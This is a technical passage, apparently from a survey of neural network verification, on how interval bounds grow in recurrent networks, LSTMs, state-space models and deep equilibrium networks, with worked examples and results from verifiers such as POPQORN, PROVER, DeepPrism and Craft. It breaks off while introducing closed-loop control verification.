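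For interval bounds, the repeated matrix W brings back the situation of Moore's rotating square.

### A shrinking state in a growing box

Suppose that a network has two hidden units and that W rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%. Suppose also that both units stay in their linear range, as ReLUs do while they are active. As in the earlier example of a shrinking rotation, ρ(W) is 0.9 and ρ(|W|) is about 1.27, so the true uncertainty shrinks while the box grows. For a starting state with radius 1 in each coordinate and exactly known inputs, the radii are:

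| Steps | Optimal box | Layerwise box | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 3.34 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 11.2 | 1/32 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 124 | 1/1,024 |

Both columns are proportional to the starting radius, so a starting radius of 0.001 gives a true radius of 0.00012 and a computed radius of 0.12.

In a robustness test, the starting state is usually exact and the uncertainty enters with the inputs. If each step adds an uncertainty of 0.01 to both units, the true radius is about 0.105 after 20 steps and never exceeds 0.12, because the effect of each input decays over time. The layerwise radius is 4.5 after the same 20 steps and keeps growing by about 27% per step. Affine forms and back-substitution give the exact radius here because the example is linear.

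Larger networks can do much worse, especially if their recurrent weights are orthogonal. Designers choose such weights to keep training stable. Training computes how an early state affected the final error by multiplying a vector of derivatives by the transpose of W once per step. If W stretches vectors, the derivatives can explode, and if it shrinks them, they vanish. An orthogonal W keeps the vector's length constant.

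Random orthogonal recurrent weights are close to the worst case for boxes. As with the random orthogonal layers discussed earlier, the layerwise box grows about eightfold per step at width 100, where the maximum is tenfold. After 20 steps its radius is about 10^18 times the starting radius, while the radius of the optimal box never exceeds 10 times the starting radius. The identity matrix is also orthogonal and causes no growth, but training usually moves the weights away from it.

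A change of coordinates would remove most of this growth. In suitable coordinates, any orthogonal matrix only rotates separate planes and reverses some axes, so a box grows by a factor of at most √2 per step, however wide the layer is. But a recurrent network applies its activation function to the original coordinates, so a verifier would have to convert back at every step.

### Limits set by activation functions

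Tanh keeps every hidden state between −1 and 1, so the box cannot grow beyond that range. This prevents overflow, but the bounds are often still too wide to prove anything. With the same W, tanh units, no bias and no further inputs, every true state converges to zero, because W shrinks the state by 10% at each step and tanh never increases a number's magnitude. IBP instead replaces the radius r with tanh(1.27r) at each step, so the box converges to [−0.73, 0.73] for each unit, however small the starting radius.

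With random orthogonal weights at width 100, an interval radius of 0.01 around zero grows past 0.999 after three steps. The box then contains almost every state that the network could represent. Tanh can also narrow the intervals if the states lie far from zero. Its slope at 2 is 0.07, so a narrow interval there becomes about 14 times narrower.

ReLU has no upper limit, but it keeps states from being negative, which can be enough to stop the growth. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries replaced by zero, and let the vector c hold upper limits, none below zero, on the input and bias terms. For upper bounds u on the state, one step gives at most

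W⁺u + c,

because negative weights multiply states that are at least zero and so cannot raise the result. If ρ(W⁺) is below 1, repeating this step leads to a finite limit, (I − W⁺)^(−1)c. The next section treats such iterations in general.

The rotation example meets this condition. Its W has rows (0.64, −0.64) and (0.64, 0.64), so W⁺ is triangular and ρ(W⁺) is 0.64. Suppose the state starts at zero and each unit receives an input between −1 and 1 at every step. The upper bounds then settle at 2.75 and 7.56, while the true maxima are 2.27 and 4.11. The box is too wide but remains usable for any number of steps. Without the ReLUs, the layerwise radius would reach about 450 after 20 steps.

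Few large networks with ordinary weights benefit from this limit. In a random orthogonal matrix of width 100, the positive entries of a row add up to about 4, so the upper bounds can still grow fourfold per step. For Gaussian weights, ρ(W⁺) is about 1 when the standard deviation is √(2π)/n. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* uses this same small initialization to keep boxes from growing in feedforward ReLU networks.

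### Gates that multiply each other

Many recurrent networks use long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, which store information in a second vector called the cell state, c. Three gates with values between 0 and 1 control it. The forget gate f decides how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate i how much of a candidate value g to add, and the output gate o how much to pass on:

- c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g
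- h(t) = o · tanh(c(t))

All products are elementwise. The network computes f, i and o by applying a sigmoid, and g by applying tanh, each to its own affine function of x(t) and h(t−1).

Because the gates share their inputs, multiplying their intervals causes a dependency problem even within a single step. Suppose i and g receive the same number v between −1 and 1. The sigmoid gate i then lies in [0.27, 0.73] and the tanh candidate g in [−0.76, 0.76], so interval arithmetic bounds their product by [−0.56, 0.56]. The lower bound multiplies the largest i by the smallest g, which would require v to be 1 and −1 at once. The true range is [−0.21, 0.56].

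The cell state also lacks the limit that tanh places on h. If the forget gate's upper bound is 0.9, the bound on the cell state can rise to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the gate's upper bound is close to 1, the bound on the cell state can rise by almost 1 per step.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has a single state and mixes the old value with a candidate n, using h(t) = (1 − z) · n + z · h(t−1). If n and h(t−1) both lie in [0.4, 0.6] and the gate z lies in [0, 1], the result is a weighted average and must also lie in [0.4, 0.6]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1.2] because it treats the two occurrences of z as independent. Rewriting the formula as n + z · (h(t−1) − n) narrows this to [0.2, 0.8].

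### Bounding products with planes

To keep the relation between gates, a verifier can bound a product from above and below by planes, just as it bounds a ReLU by lines. For the product of a sigmoid of v and a tanh of z, it searches for numbers A, B and C such that the plane Av + Bz + C lies above the whole surface, and for three more that give a plane below it. Back-substitution then replaces v and z with the expressions that produced them, so shared inputs can cancel.

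*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach for unrolled LSTMs and GRUs. Its verifier is slow because it searches for each plane by gradient descent. Analyzing 1,000 inputs on 16 graphics processors took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for those with 14.

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) instead carries a zonotope through the network. For tanh on [l, u], Cert-RNN uses two parallel lines with the slope of the chord between the endpoints, while DeepZ uses the smaller of tanh's slopes at the two endpoints. On [−1, 1], the chord rule gives a new noise coefficient of 0.08 and an output range of ±0.84, while DeepZ's rule gives a coefficient of 0.34 and the exact range, ±0.76. The chord rule therefore preserves much more of the relation to the input but gives a wider interval for the neuron itself.

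*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) avoids part of this trade-off by propagating two zonotopes and intersecting the intervals they give. In its tests, this certified up to 2.18 times as many inputs as a single zonotope. POPQORN's formulas already allow a change at every step of a sequence, although *RNN-Guard* presents its method as the first certified defence against changes to several steps at once.

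Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find the planes faster in their verifier, PROVER. It constructs a lower plane as follows, and an upper one by the same method:

1. It samples 100 points on the surface.
2. It solves a small linear program for the plane that is closest to these points without rising above any of them.
3. It calculates exactly how far the plane rises above the surface between the samples, and lowers it by that amount.

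PROVER can also compute five valid planes from different parts of the input region and take their weighted average. Any such average is also valid, so PROVER can use gradient descent to choose the weights that most improve the final bound. For changes to the first of seven steps, PROVER took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with averaged planes, compared with 2,160 seconds for POPQORN. Both versions of PROVER also certified larger changes than POPQORN.

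Ryou and colleagues illustrate the method with one LSTM cell that has an input x in [−1.2, 1.2] and two hidden units. All gates of the first unit receive x, and all gates of the second receive 0.5x + 1. The task is to prove that h2 is always greater than h1:

| Method | Lower bound on h2 − h1 |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.30 |
| Single planes | −0.11 |
| Averaged planes | 0.01 |
| True minimum | 0.10 |

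With single planes, the coefficient of x is about 0.10 in the bound on h2 and about 0.13 in the bound on h1, so most of the dependence on x cancels in the difference. Interval arithmetic cannot account for this cancellation. The proof succeeds only with the averaged planes.

Using intervals can reduce the number of inputs a verifier certifies, even if it uses them only before the recurrent part. The verifier PROVER certifies speech classifiers whose preprocessing squares the signal's frequency components and takes logarithms. When Ryou and colleagues replaced their linear bounds for these two operations with intervals, the share of spoken-digit recordings certified fell from 86% to 61% for noise at −90 decibels relative to the signal, and from 70% to 20% at −80 decibels.

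DeepPrism, a newer verifier described in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), chooses the planes differently. It minimizes a weighted sum of the distance between the two planes at the centre and the amount by which each plane tilts. This objective splits into one term for each plane, and no constraint links the two, so solving for each plane separately would give the same result. The improvement over PROVER therefore cannot come from choosing both planes together, although the paper attributes it to that.

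The penalty on tilt is a more likely explanation. A plane without tilt is a constant bound, as in IBP, so DeepPrism's planes lie between IBP's bounds and the closest-fitting planes. Krukowski and colleagues also found that an intermediate rule worked best for ReLUs.

### Certified rates and sequence length

Researchers often test these verifiers on MNIST images cut into strips, which the network reads one after another. Cutting an image into more strips lengthens the sequence without changing the image or the number of pixels. Ko and colleagues measured the largest ε for which POPQORN could certify an image when every pixel may change by ε. They also ran an attack that searches for a small change that alters the answer. The averages for networks with 32 hidden units are:

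| Network | Steps | Certified ε | ε found by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, tanh or similar | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 13 |
| Plain, tanh or similar | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 19 |
| Plain, tanh or similar | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 | 32 |

The true limit lies between the two values of ε. As the sequence grows from 4 to 14 steps, the certified value falls by at least half, but the changes needed for a successful attack do not shrink. The certified value therefore probably falls mostly because the bounds get looser, not because the networks become more fragile. The gap may also widen partly because the attacks work less well on longer sequences.

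Later verifiers also certify a smaller share of images as sequences get longer. The next table gives this share for LSTMs with one layer of 32 units. The rows for different ε come from different studies with separately trained networks, so only rows with the same ε are directly comparable.

| Verifier | ε | 4 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVER, single planes | 0.01 | 89% | 56% |
| PROVER, averaged planes | 0.01 | 91% | 63% |
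| RNN-Guard | 0.012 | 40% | 7% |
| PROVER, single planes | 0.012 | 45% | 14% |
| DeepPrism, single planes | 0.012 | 83% | 53% |

DeepPrism's advantage is smaller on other data. On a set of spoken commands, it certified 46% of recordings at −100 decibels, against 44% for PROVER. Lin and colleagues also find that the two methods differ little once both combine several planes. Finer subdivision still helps. For a two-layer LSTM at ε = 0.02, DeepPrism certified 18% of images after cutting each gate's input rectangle into two triangles, and 64% after cutting it into 16 smaller rectangles, though the time per image rose from about 14 to 38 seconds.

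Both POPQORN and PROVER certify smaller changes at early steps than at late ones. Ko and colleagues saw this in handwriting recorded as pen strokes. They suggest that the network really is more sensitive to early strokes, because each stroke affects the position of everything after it. Ryou and colleagues saw it in image strips and attribute it to approximation errors, which pass through more steps when the change comes early. Both effects can occur together, and the certified values alone are not enough to separate them.

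Another remedy is to split a neuron's input interval, usually at zero, and prove the property for each part. A split ReLU becomes exact, and a split tanh gets closer-fitting lines. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, add this to POPQORN. They rank neurons by their estimated influence on the output, keep the top five candidates and start with the earliest, since a tighter bound there improves all later steps. For each of 50 CIFAR-10 images they raised ε until POPQORN failed, then tested whether splitting could recover the proof. With 64 hidden units, it did so for:

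| Steps | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| 12 | 26 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 24 | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 32 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

ε rose in steps of 0.001, so a recovered proof may extend the certified range only slightly. Lin and Hong explain the decline by the fixed number of splits, which removes a smaller share of the total error in a longer sequence. LSTMs show a similar decline. With eight hidden units, splitting recovered 38 of 49 failed proofs at two steps but only 15 of 50 at seven.

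As with feedforward networks, training on the bounds can tighten them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) finds that training with IBP does this for language models when an attacker may replace input words. Zhang and colleagues report that training with their own bounds raised certified accuracy by 15 to 68 percentage points over other training methods.

### Invariants instead of unrolling

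Jacoby and colleagues avoid unrolling by looking for an invariant, a statement about the hidden state that is true at the start and remains true after every step. A verifier then needs to analyze only one copy of the layer.

Their introductory example has a single hidden unit, h(t) = ReLU(h(t−1) + x(t)), with h(0) = 0 and inputs between −3 and 3. The task is to prove that h stays below 16 for five steps:

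1. Propose the invariant h(t) ≤ 3t.
2. Check the start, where h(0) = 0.
3. Check one step. If h(t−1) is at most 3(t−1), then h(t) is at most 3(t−1) + 3 = 3t.
4. Conclude that h is at most 15 through step five.

The recurrent weight is 1, so ρ(W⁺) is 1 and the bound grows steadily instead of converging or growing exponentially. For larger networks, the paper's tool, RnnVerify, uses an optimization program to propose a lower and an upper bound for each hidden unit, both proportional to t. A feedforward verifier then checks the induction step. If the bounds hold but are too weak to prove the property, the tool tries tighter ones.

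RnnVerify proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a verifier based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. On six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each, RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness properties (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds. These sequences had 2 to 20 steps, and each recurrent layer had at most eight units with memory.

The tool proved fewer properties for longer sequences, because its bounds keep growing with t while the actual values usually do not. For example, in the ReLU version of the rotation example, the tightest valid invariant of this form over 20 steps allows the second unit to reach about 33, while IBP's limit is 7.56 and the true maximum is 4.11.

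These invariants are also subject to the wrapping effect because they describe a box, with a separate bound for each hidden unit. If the units in the rotation example stay in their linear range and receive uncertain inputs, no invariant of this form lasts more than four steps. From the fifth step on, |W| enlarges the box faster than a bound proportional to t can grow.

### State-space models

State-space models are newer sequence models with a linear recurrence. Their nonlinear operations come between layers and do not feed back into the state. *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks* (2026) analyzes a common version called S4D-Lin, whose state consists of complex numbers. In a time step of length τ, the model multiplies the j-th number by e^(−τ/2), rotates it by πjτ radians, and then adds a multiple of the current input.

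This is Moore's rotation with some shrinkage. For τ = 0.1 and j = 1, each step rotates the number by 18 degrees and shrinks it by about 5%. A verifier that stores the real and imaginary parts as two intervals multiplies their radii by 1.20 at each step. After 100 steps from a starting radius of 1, the true radius is 0.007, but the computed radius is about 74 million. As in Moore's example, shorter time steps increase the growth over a fixed period.

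Here the verifier can avoid the problem because no activation function interrupts the recurrence. It can enclose each complex number in a disc, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the radius shrinks by 5% per step, as the true state does. Alternatively, it can merge all the steps, as with adjacent affine layers. Each output of the linear recurrence is then a weighted sum of the current and past inputs, and IBP gives its exact range for a box of inputs. Excess can still arise when these outputs pass through the nonlinear operations into the next layer.

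Selective state-space models, such as Mamba, multiply the old state by a factor that depends on the current input x(t). This factor controls how much of the state is kept, much like an LSTM's forget gate. The weights of past inputs are no longer fixed, so merging the steps no longer gives exact bounds. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) addresses how perturbations affect these models at every sequence length. Verification of these models has been studied much less than verification of LSTMs, and *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) describes it as largely unexplored.

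## Deep equilibrium networks: intervals iterated to a fixed point

If a recurrent network reads the same input at every step, its hidden state may settle at a value that further steps do not change. A deep equilibrium network uses this value directly. Its hidden state is the solution z of

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

where x is the input and σ is the activation function. An affine layer then turns z into the output. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, compute z with a root-finding algorithm. The result is equivalent to running an infinitely deep network whose layers all share the same weights, but training needs only a constant amount of memory.

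A deep equilibrium network has no last layer where IBP can stop. IBP must find a box that contains the solution of the network's fixed-point equation for every permitted input, and that equation may have one solution, several or none.

### When the equation has exactly one solution

Contraction is the simplest way to guarantee a single solution. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never increase the distance between two numbers. If W shrinks every vector by at least some fixed factor, applying the layer brings any two states closer together by at least that factor, and repeating it converges to the same solution from any starting point.

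Winston and Kolter introduced a weaker condition in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020). For some margin m above zero, every vector v must satisfy v·Wv ≤ (1 − m)|v|², where the dot denotes the inner product. W may then rotate or reverse a state by any amount, but it may not push the state too far in the state's own direction. Their networks meet the condition by construction, because training adjusts two unrestricted matrices P and Q and sets

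W = (1 − m)I − PᵀP + Q − Qᵀ.

The part Q − Qᵀ contributes nothing to v·Wv, and −PᵀP can only lower it.

There cannot be two different solutions. Let d be the difference between any two, so the inputs to their activation functions differ by Wd. An activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 can shrink each coordinate of this input difference but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign, so |d|² ≤ d·Wd. The condition gives d·Wd ≤ (1 − m)|d|², and both inequalities can hold only if d is zero.

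The margin m also limits how much the weights can change. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies the effect of rounding the weights to save memory. The solution remains unique if the matrix that rounding adds to W stretches every vector by a factor of less than m.

### What a box needs

Suppose that every input has radius ε and that the current box for z has radius vector r. One step of IBP gives a radius of at most |W|r + |U|ε, where ε stands for the vector of input radii. Repeating the step leads towards a solution of

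r = |W|r + |U|ε.

If ρ(|W|) is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, (I − |W|)^(−1)|U|ε, which is finite and nonnegative. It is the sum of |U|ε, |W||U|ε, |W|²|U|ε and so on, with one term for each layer of the infinitely deep network. If all units stay in a range where the activation function has slope 1, the optimal radius is |(I − W)^(−1)U|ε. Terms with opposite signs can cancel inside this absolute value, as they can in |A^t|.

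Neither guarantee of a unique solution implies the condition on |W|. The rotation that shrinks the state by 10%, from the section on recurrent networks, is a contraction, yet its ρ(|W|) is about 1.27. An example from Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, is more extreme. It has ReLU units, no bias and these weights:

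- W has rows (−4, −1) and (1, −4)
- U has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1)

The output is z1 − z2, and a positive output means class 1. The input x1 lies in [0.15, 0.25] and x2 lies in [0.45, 0.55]. W satisfies the monotone condition, so the solution is unique. Both units are active, and solving the two linear equations gives an output of (5x1 − x2)/13. This output ranges from 0.015 to 0.062, so the network assigns every permitted input to class 1.

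IBP cannot establish this by iterating the layer. Because each row of |W| sums to 5, the radius equation for each unit is r = 5r + 0.1. Its only solution is r = −0.025, and a radius cannot be negative.

ReLU clipping still gives finite bounds. As with recurrent networks, only the positive part of W can raise an upper bound, and its only nonzero entry here is the weight 1 from z1 to z2. So z1 is at most 0.8 and z2 is at most 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Both lower bounds are zero. Another step of IBP maps the box [0, 0.8] × [0, 1.2] to itself, so the bounds never improve. The intervals for z1 and z2 are 21 and 31 times as wide as the true ranges.

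To give valid bounds, the iteration must also start from a box that contains the solution. Every later box then contains it too, because the layer maps the solution to itself. If the layer is instead repeated from zero at the centre of the input box, the state alternates between (0.7, 0.3) and (0, 0) and never approaches the solution. Interval bounds computed from zero follow these states, and after two steps their box no longer contains the solution.

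### Damping and negative diagonal weights

Solvers avoid such oscillation by moving only part of the way at each step. With a step size α between 0 and 1, a damped iteration replaces z by

ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)).

For any α above zero, this has the same solutions as the original equation. It multiplies z by the matrix (1 − α)I + αW, where the positive term 1 − α offsets a negative diagonal weight. With α = 1/10, the matrix in the example has rows (0.5, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.5). Each radius now follows r → 0.6r + 0.01 and converges to 0.025, close to the optimal 0.019.

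The general condition follows from the absolute row sums. If α is at most 1/(1 − W_ii), the diagonal entry 1 − α + αW_ii is not negative, and row i adds up to

1 − α(1 − W_ii − Σ_{j≠i}|W_ij|).

This is below 1 exactly when W_ii + Σ_{j≠i}|W_ij| is below 1. μ∞(W) is the largest value of that expression over all rows. In *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021) prove that μ∞(W) < 1 guarantees a unique solution and that a suitably damped iteration contracts towards it in the maximum norm, which measures a vector by its largest coordinate in absolute value. Weighting the coordinates differently in that norm relaxes the condition further. In the example, μ∞(W) is −4 + 1 = −3. Positive diagonal weights do not help in this way, because they count in full under either condition.

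Jafarpour and colleagues place the damping outside the activation function, as (1 − α)z + αReLU(Wz + Ux + b). This damping works for single states but not in plain interval arithmetic, because z occurs twice. For α = 1/10, the radius would grow by a factor of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 per step. Damping therefore narrows a box only if the program merges the terms in z before taking absolute values.

*Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same group, avoids the problem in another way. It computes the box from an "embedded" network with two copies of every neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper bound. IBP normally combines a negative weight with the opposite bound. The embedded network does this for weights between different neurons, but it combines each neuron's weight on itself, W_ii, with the same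 bound even when the weight is negative. This is valid because z_i rises whenever the rest of its input rises, if W_ii < 1. The condition μ∞(W) < 1 again guarantees a unique solution. For the example, the radius is 0.025, the same as for the damped box.

The table also includes a bound from the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. Jafarpour and colleagues bound this constant by multiplying the largest absolute row sum of U by that of the output layer and dividing by 1 − μ∞(W), with μ∞(W) set to zero if it is negative.

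| Method | z1 | z2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP without damping | [0, 0.8] | [0, 1.2] | [−1.2, 0.8] |
| Lipschitz constant | [0.023, 0.223] | [−0.015, 0.185] | [−0.162, 0.238] |
| Damped box or embedded network | [0.098, 0.148] | [0.060, 0.110] | [−0.012, 0.088] |
| Optimal box for z | [0.104, 0.142] | [0.065, 0.104] | [0, 0.077] |
| True range | [0.104, 0.142] | [0.065, 0.104] | [0.015, 0.062] |

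Even the optimal box for z fails to prove that the output is positive, because it ignores how z1 and z2 vary together.

Damping does not stop the box from growing when W has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), which rotates the state by 90 degrees and doubles it. The monotone condition holds with m = 1 because v·Wv is always zero. But W has no negative diagonal entries to cancel the damping term, so the absolute row sums of the damped update are 1 + α for every step size α. In the linear range with U = I, the true radius is 0.6ε, while the box grows without limit.

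### Building the condition into the weights

A network can be trained so that it always meets the condition that boxes need. Jafarpour and colleagues start from an unrestricted matrix T, subtract from each diagonal entry the sum of the absolute values in its row, and add a constant γ below 1. The resulting W has μ∞(W) ≤ γ for any T. In their MNIST tests with 100 hidden units, this network reached 97.7% accuracy, compared with 97.6% for a monotone network and 97.2% for one whose absolute row sums had to stay below 0.95. The restriction therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy on this easy dataset.

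Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, further restrict the weights of a monotone network and train it for certified robustness. The network's upper and lower bounds solve a second equilibrium equation, modelled on IBP, and the restriction on the weights guarantees that this equation also has exactly one solution. These are the bounds IBP would return for an infinitely deep network with shared weights. Wei and Kolter report certified robustness comparable to that of ordinary networks of similar size.

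The concurrent *CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) solves the same kind of interval equation but keeps W close to a scaled orthogonal matrix. Li and colleagues show that the interval equation is a contraction if |W| shrinks every vector, which is a stricter condition than W shrinking every vector. Taking the absolute values of an n × n orthogonal matrix's entries can increase its largest stretch from 1 to as much as √n, so they divide the weights by √n.

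This scaling is barely more cautious than necessary, since a random orthogonal layer typically enlarges a box by about 80% of that factor. But it also means that each pass through the layer reduces the influence of the previous state by a factor of at least √n. At n = 100, three passes reduce the influence of the starting state at least a thousandfold, so a few layers could closely approximate the infinitely deep network.

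On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Li and colleagues give these certified accuracies:

| Network | Passes through the training data | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 70 | 31.2% |
| CerDEQ | 70 | 32.8% |
| Wei and Kolter's network | 280 | 33.1% |
| CerDEQ | 200 | 35.0% |

Their best CerDEQ run reached 35.3%. *CTBENCH* later reported the same figure for a seven-layer convolutional network with well-tuned IBP training, so the apparent advantage of equilibrium layers may have come from comparing them with a weaker baseline.

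### Craft: containment as the proof

For monotone networks that did not have such training, Müller and colleagues replace the box with a zonotope. Their verifier, Craft, works in two phases:

1. It starts from the solution for the unperturbed input.
2. It replaces the current set by a simpler, slightly larger one, S.
3. It applies one solver step to S for all permitted inputs at once.
4. It checks whether the result lies inside S. If not, it returns to step 2 with the new set.
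5. Once the result lies inside S, it applies further solver steps without simplifying, and tests after each one whether the property holds.

Containment is sufficient because the solver is guaranteed to converge to the unique solution. For every permitted input, if one step maps S into itself, a solver that starts in S stays there, so its limit is also in S.

The damped box shows why the enlargement in step 2 helps. From a radius of zero, the rule r → 0.6r + 0.01 gives 0.01, 0.016, 0.0196 and so on. The radii approach 0.025 from below, so no box ever contains the next. From a radius of 0.03, the rule gives 0.028, so the first box contains the next and the check succeeds at once.

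The later steps narrow the set because the zonotope keeps the inputs' noise symbols. In the two-unit example, each damped step roughly halves what remains of S, while the inputs' contributions add up with their signs. The output bounds therefore approach the true range, [0.015, 0.062], and prove the property, which even the optimal box for z could not do.

Checking whether one zonotope contains another is intractable in general, and an earlier approximate method takes time that grows at least with the sixth power of the number of hidden units. Craft's simplified set is a parallelepiped plus a box. Craft checks containment mainly by expressing the segments of the inner set in the parallelepiped's axes and verifying that the absolute coefficients along each axis sum to at most 1. This takes time that grows only with the cube of the number of units. The parallelepiped's axes are the principal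 directions of the current segments, so the simplification resembles Lohner's rotated boxes.

Craft found a containing set for all of the first 100 test images in each experiment. The perturbation was 0.05 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Hidden units | Correct | Robust against attack | Certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17 s |
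| MNIST, fully connected | 87 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 16 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 200 | 99 | 80 | 26 | 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 648 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 17 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 800 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41 s |

The best earlier verifier, which uses semidefinite programming, could not handle networks with more than 87 hidden units. On the 40-unit network it certified 18 images, half as many as Craft, and took an average of 196 seconds for each.

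Müller and colleagues also tested the 87-unit network with parts of the method removed one at a time. With boxes alone, the iteration reached containment for all 100 images in 0.4 seconds each but certified none. Without the enlargement, it reached containment for 50 and certified 9. It again certified none when the same set had to show containment and prove the property, which rules out the later tightening. A finite radius is therefore not enough to certify an image, and most of the useful precision is gained after containment is proved.

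Craft can also split its input. For an aircraft-avoidance network with 100 hidden units, it certified constant advice over 82.8% of the relevant input region.

### Krawczyk and interval Newton tests

Interval analysis has its own methods for proving that an equation has a solution. They apply to an equilibrium network if the equation is written as g(z) = z − σ(Wz + Ux + b) = 0. Let Z be a box with centre c, and let G be an interval matrix that contains the derivative of g everywhere in Z. The interval Newton method encloses c − G^(−1)g(c), which requires solving a system of linear equations with interval coefficients. Krawczyk's method needs only an ordinary matrix Y that approximates the inverse of the derivative:

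K(Z) = c − Y g(c) + (I − YG)(Z − c).

Any solution in Z also lies in K(Z), so if the two boxes do not overlap, Z contains no solution. If K(Z) lies inside Z, Z contains a solution, by Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map of a closed, bounded convex set into itself has a fixed point. If K(Z) lies strictly inside Z, the solution is unique.

Y serves the same purpose as the approximate inverse in Rump's solver for linear equations. If every ReLU is active throughout Z, the derivative is exactly I − W. With Y as its inverse, I − YG is zero and K(Z) no longer depends on the width of Z. If the program also multiplies Y by U before inserting the input ranges, K(Z) is the optimal box. This works for any W with an invertible I − W, including the doubling rotation, for which damping fails.

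Unstable neurons weaken the test because each one's slope can be anywhere in [0, 1]. If both units in Müller and colleagues' example are unstable and Y uses the middle slope of 1/2, the factor that multiplies the radius of Z rises from 0 to 0.95. A box then passes only if it is at least 18 times as wide as the uncertainty entering from the inputs. In a large network with many unstable neurons, the factor can exceed 1, and every box may fail the test.

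Neither Craft nor CerDEQ uses a Krawczyk or interval Newton test. Craft's containment check is similar, but it relies on the solver's convergence, whereas the classical tests rely on Brouwer's theorem. With damped steps alone, Craft certified 26 images on the 87-unit network, but Müller and colleagues give no formal guarantee for them because the step sizes that produced containment were outside the range where convergence is proved. Brouwer's theorem would provide that guarantee, since a zonotope is convex, the damped step has the same fixed points for any positive step size, and the architecture guarantees that only one exists.

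All of these proofs are harder to interpret when a network has several solutions. For example, z = tanh(2z + x) has three solutions for every x between about −0.53 and 0.53. At x = 0 they are −0.96, 0 and 0.96. IBP maps the interval [−0.96, 0.96] to itself, but this doesn't determine which solution a solver would return.

*Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) addresses this case by following one chosen solution as the input changes gradually, with error bounds at every step. It builds on validated numerical methods that already do this for individual equations. The main difficulty is a fold, where two solutions merge and disappear. In the tanh example, the upper and middle solutions merge at x ≈ −0.53. The derivative of g is zero there, so neither a contraction argument nor Krawczyk's test can succeed. Borisevich gets past simple folds by treating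 the input and the state together as a point on a curve and moving along it.

The procedure returns either a certified solution or "inconclusive". Its running time grows polynomially with the number of requested digits if the network has suitable bounds on its derivatives and on the length of the curve. Borisevich checked the mathematical core in the proof assistant Lean, but the experiments illustrate only the training method. It is still unknown how often practical equilibrium networks satisfy the required bounds.

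## A network in a feedback loop: interval bounds over many time steps

An equilibrium network feeds its state directly back into itself. In a control system, the feedback runs through a physical system called the plant. A network acts as the controller: it reads the plant's state x, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and computes a control input u, such as a steering angle. The input changes the state, and the network reads the new state. The plant and controller form a closed loop.

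Verifying the network alone does not show that the loop is safe. The ACAS Xu properties, for example, concern a single advisory, not the aircraft's position after twenty advisories. A safety proof for the loop has to cover the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time from a given set of starting states. Computing this set exactly is generally intractable, so verifiers compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set never touches an obstacle, no trajectory from those starting states hits one.

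### Two separate losses

Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the controller computes u = −0.5x, so the state halves at every step. A verifier that bounds u separately and then adds the intervals for x and u treats u as independent of x. If the interval for x has radius r, the interval for u has radius 0.5r and their sum has radius 1.5r. After ten steps, the computed width is about 58 times the starting width, while the true width is about 0.001 times the starting width.

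This is the dependency problem, because x affects the next state both directly and through the controller. Substituting the controller's formula into the plant's equation gives x − 0.5x = 0.5x, and the excess disappears.

With two or more state variables, wrapping can remain after the substitution. A standard test case is the double integrator, an object on a line with position x1 and speed x2:

x1(t+1) = x1 + x2 + 0.5u and x2(t+1) = x2 + u.

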